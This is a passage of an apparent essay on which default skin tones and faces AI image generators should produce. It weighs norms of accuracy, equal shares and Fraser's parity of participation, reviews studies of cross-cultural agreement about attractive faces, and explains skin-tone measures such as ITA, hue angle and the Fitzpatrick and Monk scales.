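Engelmann and Susser's first reason is that accurate pictures can sustain an injustice. The internet scholar Safiya Noble found that image searches for "doctors" returned mostly men and searches for "nurses" mostly women. The results roughly matched the American professions at the time, but arguably reinforced the idea that women belong in the lower-status job. Engelmann and Susser see a case for showing a less accurate mix, though they accept reasonable arguments against it exist.

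They then ask who has the authority to say what represents a group accurately. A developer can consult the group's members, but it usually decides whom to invite, what they may discuss, and whether their answers change the model. The members may also disagree with one another.

Finally, agreeing on who decides would not define the group. People migrate, marry across groups and argue about what their culture is, so any "accurate" description chooses one of several competing accounts. Training can hide this choice because, even when developers recruit raters from many backgrounds, the usual method averages their judgements into a single numerical reward, which removes any record of their disagreement.

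These arguments are stronger against some kinds of accuracy than others. Engelmann and Susser are mainly concerned with values, customs and cultural symbols. With a border and a measuring instrument, researchers can survey skin tone in Brazil without deciding who is authentically Brazilian. The argument about injustice is also stronger when the prompt is "a judge" than when it is "a person". An accurate mix of judges may link light skin to authority, but an accurate mix of people in general doesn't link any skin tone to a role, though it may still suggest that the majority is the standard human being.

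For attractiveness, the problem of authority is much worse, because the developer must also choose whose ratings to use.

### Showing groups equally

A second candidate norm is that each group should appear equally often. The prompt "a person" gives no reason to prefer one skin tone to another, so a generator that regularly produces one more often than the others seems to violate symmetry. Equal shares also keep small groups visible. If a group makes up 1% of a population and a generator matches that population, the chance that a set of 20 pictures includes nobody from the group is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. With five groups in equal shares, the chance of missing any particular one is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%.

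If a generator shows every skin-tone category equally often, the result depends on how the categories are drawn. With three categories (light, medium and dark), a third of the pictures show dark skin. If the developer splits "light" into "very light" and "light", the dark share falls to a quarter and the two light categories together rise to half, though the principle of equal shares hasn't changed. A skin-tone scale with more steps at one end would have the same effect.

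Symmetry does not obviously support equal shares either. Treating like cases alike could mean giving each group the same chance of appearing, or giving each person the same chance, in which case the pictures will match the population. Ann and Ben could both appeal to this principle and still want different defaults. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the principle concerns cases that are *relevantly* similar, but Ann and Ben disagree about what counts as relevant.

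Equal treatment also doesn't guarantee decent treatment. The same review retells the footballer Forrest Gregg's joke that his coach, Vince Lombardi, treated all his players the same, like dogs. A generator that drew an insulting caricature of every group would pass a test of equal shares. Equal shares can also be inappropriate, since a prompt may give good reasons for an uneven mix. Google's Gemini became notorious in 2024 for ignoring such reasons in historical scenes.

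### Showing the world as it should be

Someone persuaded by the example of the doctors and nurses might want generators to depict a just world. Pictures influence what people expect, and a child who often sees dark-skinned judges may find it easier to imagine becoming a judge. If the present mix of judges results from discrimination, copying it lets past discrimination influence what the child expects.

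This norm has a clear consequence for occupations. In a world where skin colour didn't affect anyone's career, we might expect that

P(tone | "a judge") = P(tone | "a person").

Under this norm, we could infer nothing about someone's skin tone from the fact that they are a judge. Differences in age or place could make this equation false even without discrimination, but it is a reasonable first approximation. However, a generator that drew everybody pale, whatever their job, would also satisfy it. Justice doesn't prescribe how many dark-skinned people the world should contain, so this norm can't determine the default mix of skin tones for the prompt "a person".

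Its implications for looks are even less clear. A world in which everyone was good-looking would not obviously be more just. A world in which looks mattered less might be better, but it is hard to see what faces a generator should draw to depict that.

Idealized images could also conceal the injustice. If every generated boardroom is evenly mixed, viewers may conclude that real boardrooms are too. Engelmann and Susser ask when a departure from reality stops challenging an unfair hierarchy and becomes a counterproductive distortion, and note that a developer would have to weigh the benefits against reliability and trust. People also disagree about what a just world looks like, and the developer's ideal would reach everyone who used its product.

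A developer could admit that its idealised pictures are biased by the standard of accuracy and still be right to produce them. Kelly thinks morality sometimes requires bias. In Public Discourse's example, terrorists will murder a referee's family unless he fixes a basketball final. Fixing the game would be biased, but he ought to do it. Few decisions about default faces are as clear, but the example shows that an act can be biased without being wrong.

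### Not lowering anyone's standing

Engelmann and Susser propose judging a picture by whether it is just, rather than whether it is accurate. They borrow their test from the American political philosopher Nancy Fraser, whose norm of *parity of participation* requires social arrangements that let all adults deal with one another as peers. For this, people need enough money and other resources, and established cultural values must not mark them as inferior. Fraser's example of someone who has the resources but is still treated as inferior is a black Wall Street banker who can't get a taxi to stop for him.

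In *Social Justice*, a lecture from the 1990s, Fraser argues that her norm can bind people who disagree about how to live. An argument that starts from one idea of a good life won't persuade people who have a different idea, but her norm lets individuals and groups define a good life for themselves, as long as others have the same liberty. It gives everyone a right to seek esteem under fair conditions, but not a right to equal esteem, which would make esteem meaningless. Conditions are not fair, she says, when established patterns of value downgrade "nonwhiteness" and everything associated with it.

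Nobody has a right to be found beautiful, so a generator doesn't wrong a man merely by never drawing anyone who looks like him. But if a society generally treats dark skin as a defect, dark-skinned people start at a disadvantage when they seek admiration, and a default that favors light skin may add to that disadvantage.

In Engelmann and Susser's account, the norm applies between groups and within them. A group that wants a remedy must show that prevailing values lower its members' standing, and that the remedy would not lower anyone else's. White supremacists who say living beside other races hurts their self-esteem fail this test, because what they want would subordinate other people. A minority whose leaders asked for pictures that portrayed its women as inferior would also fail.

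It is harder to say whether a default face can violate the norm. In *Rethinking Recognition*, Fraser argues that the injustice she describes must work through institutions, not just through other people's attitudes or representations. Her examples are marriage laws that exclude same-sex couples and police practices that associate black people with crime. A single unflattering picture would not meet this condition. But she also includes informal customs and professional practices, and a default looks more like these because the same pattern reaches advertisers, teachers and anyone else who doesn't specify the feature. A critic would still need evidence that the pattern affects how people treat one another, which counting faces can't provide.

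One advantage of this requirement is that a critic doesn't have to prove that dark-skinned viewers feel bad about themselves. The test concerns how they can take part in society, and people can be treated as inferior without coming to feel inferior.

Fraser's norm of parity can't be measured. We can calculate a generator's distance from a census or from equal shares, but Fraser denies that any procedure could calculate whether it has achieved parity. Engelmann and Susser conclude that people have to argue in public about whether a pattern lowers someone's standing and whether a proposed change would help. This is difficult for a developer who has to release a product with some default, because engineers can't optimise a model for the outcome of an unfinished debate. The people with the most time and influence may also dominate that debate.

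However, a norm can apply to everyone even if it can't be measured. Nobody has a metric for honesty or reasonable care, yet we don't usually treat them as matters of local taste. Two societies might also judge the same default differently because they are applying the same norm to different facts. A pale default might lower many people's standing in a place where skin tone decided whom they could marry, but not in a place where it had never affected anyone's prospects.

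A thorough relativist can still object to the foundation of parity. Fraser says that parity binds everyone who agrees to fair terms of interaction among people with different values, and she associates the freedom to choose one's own way of life with modernity. Someone who believes in a natural hierarchy of birth has not agreed to those terms. Engelmann and Susser say that the norm "avoids relativism", and it does so in one respect, since a group can't justify a practice just by approving of it. But neither their argument nor Fraser's seems to settle whether the norm binds people who reject equality.

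### A separate default for each culture

If people can't agree on one default, a relativist might suggest giving each culture its own. The generator could use the user's location or the language of the prompt to choose a face that suits local expectations. A user in Lagos who asked for "a person" would no longer get a face typical of Oslo, and no single company's taste would spread across the world. The approach also seems to respect each group's freedom to decide for itself what is good.

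However, "local expectations" is ambiguous. Suppose that 20% of a country's people have light skin, but 80% of the people in its advertisements do. A default could match either the population or the advertisements, and both would be local. Matching the population is sensible for skin tone when we know which country the user means. Only matching the advertisements follows the culture's taste, and that taste may be colorist. If it is, the generator would underrepresent the country's dark-skinned people in the name of respecting their culture.

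The taste might also have come from outside, through colonial rule or imported films. A relativist can fairly reply that every culture borrows, and that a foreign origin doesn't make a taste any less its own. In Fraser's account, it matters more whether people had an equal part in making the values that now count against them. By that test, a taste for light skin could be suspect even if it was homegrown, because a local elite may have established it without giving darker-skinned people a say.

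Fraser also warns against treating a culture as if it had a single voice. Doing so pressures members to conform, discourages criticism from within, and hides the power of whoever speaks for the group. If a developer asked a country's leading modelling agencies to define the default face for that country, it would be consulting local people whose views others there may not share. Many users also don't belong neatly to one culture. It isn't clear, for example, which default a Nigerian student in Oslo should get when she writes her prompt in English.

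The relativist's best reply is that outsiders have prejudices too. A foreign company that overrules local taste in the name of equality may only be imposing its own prejudices, and its staff may not see this because they share the same assumptions. That is a good reason for the company to be cautious and listen to local critics, but not to accept whichever standard is dominant, since those critics may object to it.

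### Relative beauty and universal wrongs

A person can think beauty is relative and still believe that ranking groups of people by beauty is wrong everywhere, because the first belief is about which faces are beautiful and the second is about how people should treat one another.

A realist about beauty can also object to the ranking. Height is a matter of fact, and some populations are taller than others on average, but this doesn't entitle the taller ones to more respect. Similarly, even if one group were more beautiful in the realist's sense, its members would have no better claim to be treated as the standard.

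Relativism about beauty does not support the moral objection, although people sometimes argue that nobody should impose a ranking because no taste is correct. If no taste is correct, the ranker's taste is no worse than anyone else's, so relativism alone gives no reason to keep it out of a default. That reason has to come from a moral norm such as parity, and someone who is also a relativist about morality will deny that such a norm holds everywhere.

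Taste and morality may not be entirely separate. According to UC Santa Cruz (2025), the philosopher E. Hande Tuna suggests in "Bias Reduction as an Aesthetic Norm" (2024) that reducing bias should be a norm of aesthetic engagement. On such a view, a rater who marks down dark faces out of prejudice is failing as a viewer, much as Hume's prejudiced critic does, and even someone who thinks tastes vary blamelessly would have to make an exception for prejudiced ones. But the rater's failure would still be a separate complaint from the wrong done to dark-skinned people. For example, even if raters learned to see dark faces without prejudice, the developer might keep using a default based on their earlier scores.

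## Experiments on how far people agree about attractive faces

Charles Darwin, in *The Descent of Man* (1871), denied that the human mind contains "any universal standard of beauty with respect to the human body". He relied on reports from travellers and anatomists. He wrote that Tahitians took "long-nose" as an insult and compressed their children's noses to make them more beautiful, while Fijians admired heads with a broad, rounded back.

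Darwin thought that people everywhere preferred the typical features they were used to seeing, slightly exaggerated. In his view, this rule gave each people a different ideal. Europeans would admire strikingly oval faces and straight features, while people used to broad faces and black skin would admire striking examples of those.

Psychologists have tested how much people from different places disagree about which faces are attractive by having them rate the same photographs. Earlier reports about customs can't establish the extent of that disagreement.

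### Agreement between panels

*Maxims or Myths of Beauty* (Langlois, Kalakanis and colleagues, 2000) is a meta-analysis of research from 1932 to 1999. In most of the studies, raters scored photographs on a numbered scale or ranked them. The researchers calculated agreement in two ways. The first is the correlation between two individual raters, which is 1 if their ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if their ratings are unrelated. The second is an estimate of how well a panel's average ratings would match those of a similar panel.

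| Raters | Samples | Two individuals | Panel averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same culture and ethnic group as the faces | 88 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Different ethnic groups in one culture | 9 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Different countries and ethnic groups | 17 | 0.71 | 0.94 |

Langlois and colleagues took the figure of 0.94 for agreement between cultures as evidence against the idea that each culture teaches its own standard of attractiveness, and suggested that there may be a universal standard. If each culture did teach its own, people should agree with their neighbours but not with foreigners.

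The table doesn't show that people agree more across cultures than within them. The rows come from different studies with different faces, and people agree more easily about a varied set of faces than about similar ones. The 17 cross-cultural samples also came from only nine studies, whose results varied widely.

Langlois and colleagues based their conclusions on the panel figures because they wanted to know how far raters in general would agree. But each viewer of a generated face is an individual, and the figures for agreement between individuals are much lower.

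### How panels can agree when individuals don't

Suppose many people rate the same faces, and the variance of their ratings (a measure of spread) is 1. Shared taste contributes 0.3, private taste contributes 0.3, and the remaining 0.4 is noise, such as a passing mood or a careless click. Two people's ratings have only shared taste in common, so they correlate at 0.3. If one person rates the faces twice, her two sets of ratings have both shared and private taste in common, so they correlate at 0.6.

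Averaging over a panel leaves the shared part intact, but private tastes and noise largely cancel out. The correlation between the averages of two panels of n people is

r = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7/n).

For panels of 50, this is 0.3/0.314, or about 0.96. We can also calculate how often two panels would prefer the same one of two randomly chosen faces, if the ratings follow a bell curve:

| People in each panel | Correlation | Same preference |
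|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 60% |
| 5 | 0.68 | 74% |
| 10 | 0.81 | 80% |
| 50 | 0.96 | 90% |
| 200 | 0.99 | 95% |

Each person's taste is the same in every row, and half of that stable taste is particular to them. Two people agree on which of two faces they prefer only slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance. Even without any noise, they would agree only 67% of the time.

Hönekopp (2006), in *Once more*, argued that experts on facial attractiveness had made this mistake by treating high values of Cronbach's alpha, a statistic for the reliability of a panel, as evidence that people's standards are largely shared. Alpha rises with the number of raters, just as the correlation does in the table. In three experiments with varied faces and raters, Hönekopp found that private taste influenced judgments of attractiveness about as much as shared taste did.

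Researchers can separate private taste from noise by having the same people rate the same faces twice. If a woman rates a face higher than everyone else both times, she probably likes it, but if she does so only once, it may have been chance. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) had 95 women in Vienna rate 100 men's faces twice, a week apart. Among the women asked for their own taste, 44.7% of the variance was shared and 25.7% private. Another 9.9% arose because some women gave higher ratings overall, which could reflect taste or just a different use of the scale. Private taste therefore made up 36% of stable taste if we exclude that part, or 44% if we include it. Alpha, which measures how consistent the ratings are across the whole group, was above 0.98, although pairs of women correlated at only about 0.5.

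The women agreed much more about faces than about abstract paintings, where private taste made up at least 74% of the total. The proportion for faces depends on which faces people see. Leder and colleagues chose faces that ranged from plain to handsome because a uniform set can make private taste look more important. If an image generator's faces are all conventionally good-looking, people will probably agree less about which is most attractive than they would about a random group of strangers.

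Leder and colleagues also asked half of the women to ignore their own taste and rate the faces as other people would. The average ratings from the two halves correlated at 0.98. The women evidently knew the common standard well, even though many of their own preferences differed from it. Raters who want to give the expected answer could therefore make a panel appear to agree more than its members really do.

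### Where private taste comes from

In 2015, Laura Germine and colleagues used twins to study why people's tastes in faces differ. According to the New Statesman, 547 pairs of identical twins and 214 pairs of fraternal twins rated 102 female and 98 male faces. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people, so identical twins would agree much more than fraternal twins if genes were the main reason that tastes differ. The researchers instead attributed 78% of the variation in individual taste to experiences that even twins in the same family don't share.

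According to Medical News Today, they also found that two people chosen at random agreed 48% and disagreed 52%, after allowing for inconsistency in each person's own ratings. This is close to the even split between shared and private taste in the worked example. The 48% figure doesn't mean that two people gave the same rating to 48 faces out of 100.

A later study, *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, confirmed that genes have little effect on which images a person prefers. But it found that genes substantially affect how typical a person's taste is and how generously they rate images overall.

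Twin studies explain differences between people, so they can't show whether the taste people share is innate. For example, most differences in how many legs people have are due to accidents and illness, but people normally have two because of their genes.

### Differences between cultures

Some of the remaining disagreement is between people of different cultures. In *Modeling individual preferences reveals that face beauty is not universally perceived* (2021), Zhan, Liu and colleagues studied 40 white Western European men and 40 Chinese men, most of them in their early twenties. Each man rated 1,950 computer-generated faces of 25-year-old women. A program varied the shape and colouring of the faces at random, so the researchers could calculate which features raised each man's ratings without guessing beforehand which ones mattered.

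The European and Chinese men both preferred smaller faces with prominent foreheads. But the Europeans liked fuller, poutier mouths, while the Chinese men liked higher nose bridges and more pointed chins. Differences between the two groups accounted for about as much of the variation in their preferences as differences between individuals did.

Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A data driven test for cross cultural differences in face preferences*, also found that Chinese and white British raters used the information in women's faces differently. They argued that researchers who test only the features named by existing theories can miss such differences. Two groups may rank a set of photographs similarly while responding to different features of the faces.

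The strongest recent evidence for agreement comes from *Self-reported social media use does not affect cross-cultural consensus in first impressions* (Fiala, Wacewicz and colleagues, 2026). More than 400 people in Czechia, Australia, New Zealand, Turkey, Colombia, Vietnam and South Africa rated photographs of 195 Czechs, who wore black T-shirts and no make-up. The groups' ratings of the men's attractiveness correlated above 0.7, and agreement about the women was moderate to high. These figures compare groups, so differences in individual taste largely cancel out.

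The correlation between two groups' ratings was higher when both groups came from the same country, by 0.13 for women's faces and 0.12 for men's, so culture made a modest but consistent difference. The Vietnamese raters agreed with the others about which women were attractive, but agreed no more than chance about which women looked dominant. The agreement on attractiveness is unlikely to be an artefact of the method, since the method did not produce the same agreement on dominance.

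### Youth, symmetry and pale skin

The imagined default face is young, symmetrical and pale, and the evidence differs for each feature. Raters agree most clearly about youth. Fiala and colleagues found that older faces received lower attractiveness ratings in every group, although nobody in the photographs was older than 43. *Cross-cultural perception of female facial appearance* (Voegeli, Schoop, Prestat-Marquis and colleagues, 2021) found that ratings of women varied with the ethnicity of both the rater and the woman photographed, but declined with the woman's age everywhere.

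Facial symmetry may not matter much to attractiveness. In *Distinctiveness and femininity, rather than symmetry and masculinity, affect facial attractiveness*, Kleisner, Tureček and colleagues measured 1,550 faces from ten countries on four continents, which local people of the opposite sex had rated for attractiveness. Symmetry had no effect on the ratings once the researchers took into account how unusual a face was. They suggest that people dislike lopsided faces because they are unusual, rather than because of the asymmetry itself. Feminine features made women more attractive in every country, but masculine features did not make men more attractive.

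Preferences about skin colour differ between groups. The Europeans in Zhan and colleagues' experiment preferred skin darker and redder than average, which fits Widdows's observation that many pale people tan. The Chinese men preferred lighter skin. The Europeans kept their preference when they rated East Asian faces, while the Chinese men's preference weakened when they rated European ones. In *Data-driven mathematical model of East-Asian facial attractiveness*, Japanese raters also preferred brighter skin, in both men and women.

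Raters may also differ in how much they rely on colour. Fiala and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Vinet Coetzee and others in which South Africans used skin colour to judge local faces, while Europeans judging the same faces relied on shape.

Fiala and colleagues found no effect of skin lightness in any country. But all of their photographs showed white Czechs, so no rater compared a pale person with a dark-skinned one. Zhan and colleagues likewise varied skin colour only within the natural range of one ethnic group at a time. A developer therefore can't learn from these experiments whether people in India, Nigeria or Brazil would prefer a light-skinned default to a dark-skinned one. The experiments are still evidence against the claim that everyone finds paler skin more attractive, because one group of raters preferred darker skin.

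### Why people agree

One explanation of the agreement is that people evolved to find certain features attractive because they indicated health or fertility. In *The Evolutionary Psychology of Facial Beauty*, Rhodes (2006) supports this view with evidence that people agree across cultures and that the preferences appear early in life. Infants look longer at faces that adults find attractive, although they may have learned this preference, since even young infants have already seen many faces.

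A second explanation is that people prefer faces close to the average of those they have seen, much as Kant supposed. Blended photographs become more attractive as researchers add faces, up to about 30, though this is partly because blending removes blemishes. In the ten countries Kleisner and colleagues studied, local people gave lower ratings to faces further from the local average. The averages differ between countries, so people with the same preference for average faces would favour different faces in Cameroon and in Vietnam. Darwin's account was similar, except that he thought people like their local features somewhat exaggerated.

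The exaggeration may be real too. Zhan and colleagues found that the most attractive features were well away from the average. This is compatible with Kleisner and colleagues' result if most departures from the average make a face less attractive but a few make it more so. For example, Chinese raters might find a face more attractive with a slightly higher nose bridge, but not with most other changes to the nose.

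A third explanation is that people learn the same standard from the same films, advertisements and apps. Langlois and colleagues thought their results counted against this, but they only assumed that raters in different countries had seen different media. Studies of bodies suggest that the media have some influence. According to research that Fiala and colleagues cite, people in remote communities began to adopt Western ideals of the female body when television arrived.

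Studying people who have had little contact with outsiders is the best way to separate these explanations. In 2007, Coren Apicella, Anthony Little and Frank Marlowe tested the Hadza, an isolated hunter-gatherer people in northern Tanzania. The Hadza preferred average faces when the faces were Hadza, but not when they were European, whereas Europeans preferred average European faces. The Hadza are very unlikely to have learned to like average Hadza faces from mass media. But if people were born with a fixed picture of the ideal face, the Hadza should have applied it to European faces too. The results fit the idea that people inherit a tendency to prefer average faces but have to learn what an average face looks like.

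This was only one small society, and averageness is only one part of attractiveness, but the result helps explain why Vietnamese and Colombian raters judged Czech faces much as Czechs did. Fiala and colleagues think these raters have now seen enough European faces to know what a typical one looks like. On this view, the media may create agreement by showing people what foreigners look like, without persuading anyone that a particular look is best.

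Heavy users of social media did not agree with one another more than light users did, contrary to what Fiala and colleagues expected. For women's attractiveness, the difference in correlation was −0.02, with a plausible range from −0.10 to 0.07. This is weak evidence against the influence of the media in general, because everyone in the study was online and the light users could still have watched a lot of foreign television. The researchers also relied on people's own reports of how often they used social media.

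An experiment could separate the effects of averageness and admiration on which faces people find attractive. Researchers could make two versions of a television series that show each face for the same amount of time but swap the actors who play the heroes with those who play the extras. Both audiences should develop the same taste if people simply learn an average, whereas each should come to prefer faces like those of its own heroes if people learn whom to admire.

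### How an ideal can survive growing diversity

People can also share a published ideal that doesn't resemble the people around them. In *Cultural evolution of beauty standards*, Boucherie, Kumar and colleagues (2026) examined 793,199 records of models' work in advertisements, magazine covers, editorials and fashion shows from 2000 to 2024. The models became more diverse, but the typical female model's body hardly changed.

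The preprint *Cultural evolution of human beauty standards* (2025) reports that the share of non-white people among the models rose from 13% in 2011 to 44% in 2024. The spread of women's body measurements roughly doubled, but average height, waist and hips stayed the same. Most of the extra spread came from plus-size models, who were almost absent in 2011 and still only about 1% of the total in 2024.

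A few people can have this effect because the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is very sensitive to extremes. Suppose 100 models have an average hip size of 90 cm, with a standard deviation of 2 cm. If an agency replaces one of them with a woman whose hips measure 120 cm, the standard deviation rises to about 3.6 cm, but the average rises by only 0.3 cm. Someone reporting on the agency could truthfully say that its spread of sizes had almost doubled, although 99 of the 100 models were the same.

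The new diversity was also uneven. From 2017 to 2024, the odds of being plus-size were on average 4.5 times higher for non-white models than for white ones. Estimated body fat averaged 18.4% among female models based in the United States and 38.5% among American women aged 16 to 29, and the gap of about 20 percentage points did not narrow in two decades. Louis Boucherie told DTU, the Technical University of Denmark, that even the plus-size models were smaller than the average American woman.

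The study is limited as evidence about beauty. It measured the bodies of models the industry hired, and did not collect ratings of faces or test whom the public admired. For 23% of the records, software had to estimate the model's sex and ethnicity from a photograph. In the preprint, the researchers assert that the training data of image generators contain the same narrow standards, but they did not examine any of that data.

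Even so, the study shows that we can't tell whether an ideal has changed by counting skin tones. A developer could vary the skin tones in a generator's default output much more while every face stayed as young, slim and regular as before. Adding an occasional plain face would widen the range without changing what most users see.

### What agreement proves

In experiments, panels from different countries mostly agree about which faces in a set are more attractive, at least when all the faces come from one ethnic group. Individuals agree with each other much less, so a developer could reasonably predict how a large panel would rank some faces but not which one a particular user would like best.

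Agreement among raters makes it easier to defend a definition of beauty based on people's responses, since such a definition needs people to respond alike. It doesn't make attractiveness independent of observers, because a correlation between two panels is still a correlation between people's responses. None of these studies selected raters who would meet Hume's requirements for a good judge, so the agreement may be among people whose opinions he would have discounted.

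A developer could use a panel's ratings to test accuracy, for example by checking whether generated faces receive the same ratings as photographs of a random sample of the population. But two panels' ratings can correlate perfectly even if one panel gives every face 20 points less than the other. Fiala and colleagues found that average ratings of the same faces differed more between countries than within them. A score of 70 out of 100 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing who gave it, and a fair comparison needs the same panel to rate both sets of faces.

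Agreement also can't show that a norm about looks is binding on everyone. If anything, it makes lookism more serious. Langlois and colleagues found that people judge attractive adults to be better at their jobs, even when they have more information than a photograph. When employers share a taste, someone whom one employer finds plain is less likely to impress the next, so the same people are at a disadvantage wherever they apply.

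## What can and cannot be measured about skin tone

Skin tone, unlike attractiveness, seems to be measurable without raters. A colorimeter shines a known light on a patch of skin and records the colour that comes back. In *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, Weir, Li and colleagues (2025) took three readings at each of 502 places on patients' bodies, and the repeated readings had an agreement score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. But a generated face has no physical skin, so its skin tone has to be measured from the picture, which is much less reliable.

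### From colour to category

Colorimeters usually report colour in CIELAB, a system that the International Commission on Illumination introduced in 1976 to reflect how people see colour. It describes any colour with three numbers. L* is lightness, from 0 (black) to 100 (white), a* runs from green (negative) to red (positive), and b* runs from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). Skin is reddish and yellowish, so its a* and b* values are normally positive.

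Researchers often combine two of these numbers into the individual typology angle, or ITA, measured in degrees:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

A higher angle means lighter skin. Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Skin Tone Differently*, give the usual categories:

| Category | ITA |
|---|---|
| Very light | above 55° |
| Light | 41° to 55° |
| Intermediate | 28° to 41° |
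| Tan | 10° to 28° |
| Brown | −30° to 10° |
| Dark | below −30° |

Suppose the skin in a picture of a face has an L* of 60 and a b* of 18. Its ITA is arctan(10/18), or about 29°, which falls in the "intermediate" category. If an artist redraws the same face in dimmer, warmer light, L* might fall to 54 and b* rise to 20. The ITA would then be arctan(4/20), or about 11°, which falls in the "tan" category. If L* fell by one more point, the skin would be classified as "brown".

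The formula also discards information. Skin with an L* of 55 and a b* of 9 has the same ITA as the first face, although it is darker and much less yellow. The formula doesn't include redness. Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024), in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, also object that there is no theoretical reason for measuring lightness from 50. According to Weir and colleagues, the categories came from more than 35,000 measurements, all of people of European ancestry, and other researchers added the darkest categories later. This history may explain why "brown" covers 40 degrees and "intermediate" only 13. If an auditor wanted equal shares of all six categories, the four lighter ones would need twice as many people as the two darker ones.

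Calibrated instruments can give different readings for the same skin. Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues measured the foreheads of 52 volunteers with two calibrated devices. The lightness readings correlated at 0.98, but one device's individual typology angle (ITA) readings averaged about 36° lower than the other's. As with two panels of raters, scores can be highly correlated without matching. One of the devices classified a volunteer's skin as dark, although the volunteer had reported it as very light.

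Such differences can determine whether a study is acceptable. The US Food and Drug Administration has drafted guidance for testing pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin and can be less accurate on dark skin. The draft would require at least 12.5% of participants to have an ITA below −50°. One device measured 2 of the 52 volunteers (4%) below that threshold and the other measured 9 (17%), so the same group would have failed the requirement with one device and met it with the other. The researchers tested only one unit of each device. One unit may have been faulty, but they had no accepted gold standard to show which.

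### Hue as a second dimension

Two people can have equally light skin that looks quite different, because one person's is redder and the other's yellower. Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, therefore recommend reporting lightness together with a hue angle:

h* = arctan(b* / a*)

A hue angle near 0° is red and one near 90° is yellow. Skin with an a* of 14 and a b* of 16 has a hue angle of about 49°, while skin with an a* of 10 and a b* of 18 has one of about 61°. Thong and colleagues count anything above 55° as yellow, so these two skin tones would fall on different sides of the line even if their lightness (L*) was identical.

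FFHQ is a collection of 70,000 photographs of faces that researchers use to train image generators. When the faces were classified by both lightness and hue, about 53% were light and red, 29% dark and red, 13% light and yellow, and 5% dark and yellow. Checking lightness alone would have missed how few yellower faces there were. A developer could therefore balance light and dark skin and still leave out many people, including many Asians, if nearly all the faces were reddish.

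These percentages depend on the cutoffs. Thong and colleagues counted skin as dark if its L* was below 60, so the face in the ITA example is on their boundary. A cutoff of 45 would give far fewer dark faces in the same photographs. Both counts could be correct, and a reader who sees only "34% dark" can't tell which cutoff was used.

### The Fitzpatrick and Monk scales

The American dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick published his skin-type scale in 1975 to help doctors choose doses of ultraviolet light for skin treatments. Doctors ask patients how their skin reacts to the sun and assign a type from I, which always burns, to VI, which never burns. Fitzpatrick began with four types for white patients and later added types V and VI for brown and dark skin.

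The Fitzpatrick scale classifies skin by how it reacts to the sun, but researchers often use it to measure colour. When Weir and colleagues compared Fitzpatrick types with colorimeter readings, each type covered a wide range of colours, and the ranges overlapped. The scale also makes few distinctions among people with darker skin. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which the standard definitions fitted only 42% of an ethnically diverse group. A generated person has no history of sunburn, so anyone who assigns one a Fitzpatrick type has to guess how the skin would react to the sun.

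On Monk's scale, a rater picks whichever of the ten colours best matches the person. Monk developed it with Google and chose the colours to reflect the variety of people in North and South America. Having ten colours is a compromise between detail and ease of rating. Schumann and colleagues think a much finer scale, such as the anthropologist Felix von Luschan's 36-shade chart from the 1890s, would overburden raters and make them agree less.

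Monk's scale is better suited to pictures, but its colours aren't a sample of measured skin. Cook and colleagues and Weir and colleagues both note that nobody has published how Monk chose them. Cook and colleagues asked volunteers to pick the colour that matched their own skin, then compared each colour with the measured skin of the people who had picked it. Most of the ten colours were more than 15 CIELAB units from the measured skin, whereas the two sides of one person's body typically differ by about 3.5. The match was worst for lighter skin. Cook and colleagues' own scale, which they had developed from colorimeter readings, did better on this test, as one would expect given its source.

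### How people judge skin tone

*Skin Deep* (2023), a review of 50 computer-vision papers, found that researchers used many different procedures to label skin tone. Often, people look at a photograph and choose a category, but people in different places may choose different categories for the same photograph.

Schumann and colleagues asked annotators in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana to use the Monk scale to label 1,515 photographs of 19 people, whose skin tones covered the whole scale. Annotators in the same region agreed closely, with scores between 0.86 and 0.94 out of 1, but labels differed systematically between regions. In a smaller test, professional photographers in India tended to place one person between tones 3 and 5, while those in the United States tended to choose tones between 5 and 7.

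When the researchers combined all five regions, the median label was within one step of Monk's own label for 18 of the 19 people. This is good evidence that trained people can use the scale as its inventor intended. But Monk's labels are also judgements, so the result doesn't show that anyone's labels matched the people's skin colour.

Other raters have agreed less. Cu, Dundas and colleagues (2025) had three annotators rate 810 facial images of 90 patients at a San Francisco hospital. Each annotator was consistent from one occasion to the next, but agreement between annotators was moderate to low. Schumann and colleagues may have found more agreement partly because they chose people with very different skin tones.

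Cook and colleagues compared skin-tone ratings with colorimeter measurements. More than 1,500 volunteers rated photographs of eight people, four black and four white, whose faces the team had measured. After the team adjusted for measured lightness (L*), the volunteers' ratings of the black people were about two steps darker on a ten-step scale than their ratings of the white people. Changing L* by 13 to 18 points had an equally large effect on ratings, and nearly everyone the team measured had an L* between 30 and 70. Asian, black, Hispanic and white volunteers all rated the black people darker in this way, and the lightness of the faces in the photographs didn't explain the difference. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study used only eight faces, but Cook and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which perceived race also changed how light a face looked.

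Schumann and colleagues recommend using more annotators from more regions. That should reduce the influence of any one region's habits, but it can't remove a bias that every region shares. Cook and colleagues found the effect of race even with about 250 raters per photograph on each scale. An auditor who relies on human ratings may therefore be partly recording the apparent race of the faces. For example, a generator that drew only light-skinned black people might get credit for drawing dark skin.

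A race label can't replace measuring skin tone, because it varies widely within every race. *Comparison of methods for characterizing skin pigment diversity* tested several scales and instruments, partly to show that researchers can't infer pigment from the race categories used in American medical research.

People corrected for the camera better than software did. Cook and colleagues photographed each person with three cameras, and the average lightness of the faces in the images differed by as much as 23 points of L*. The volunteers' ratings differed by the equivalent of only 5 or 6 points. The volunteers apparently noticed that some pictures were over- or underexposed and corrected for it, which a program that only averages the pixels can't do.

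### What photographs do to skin

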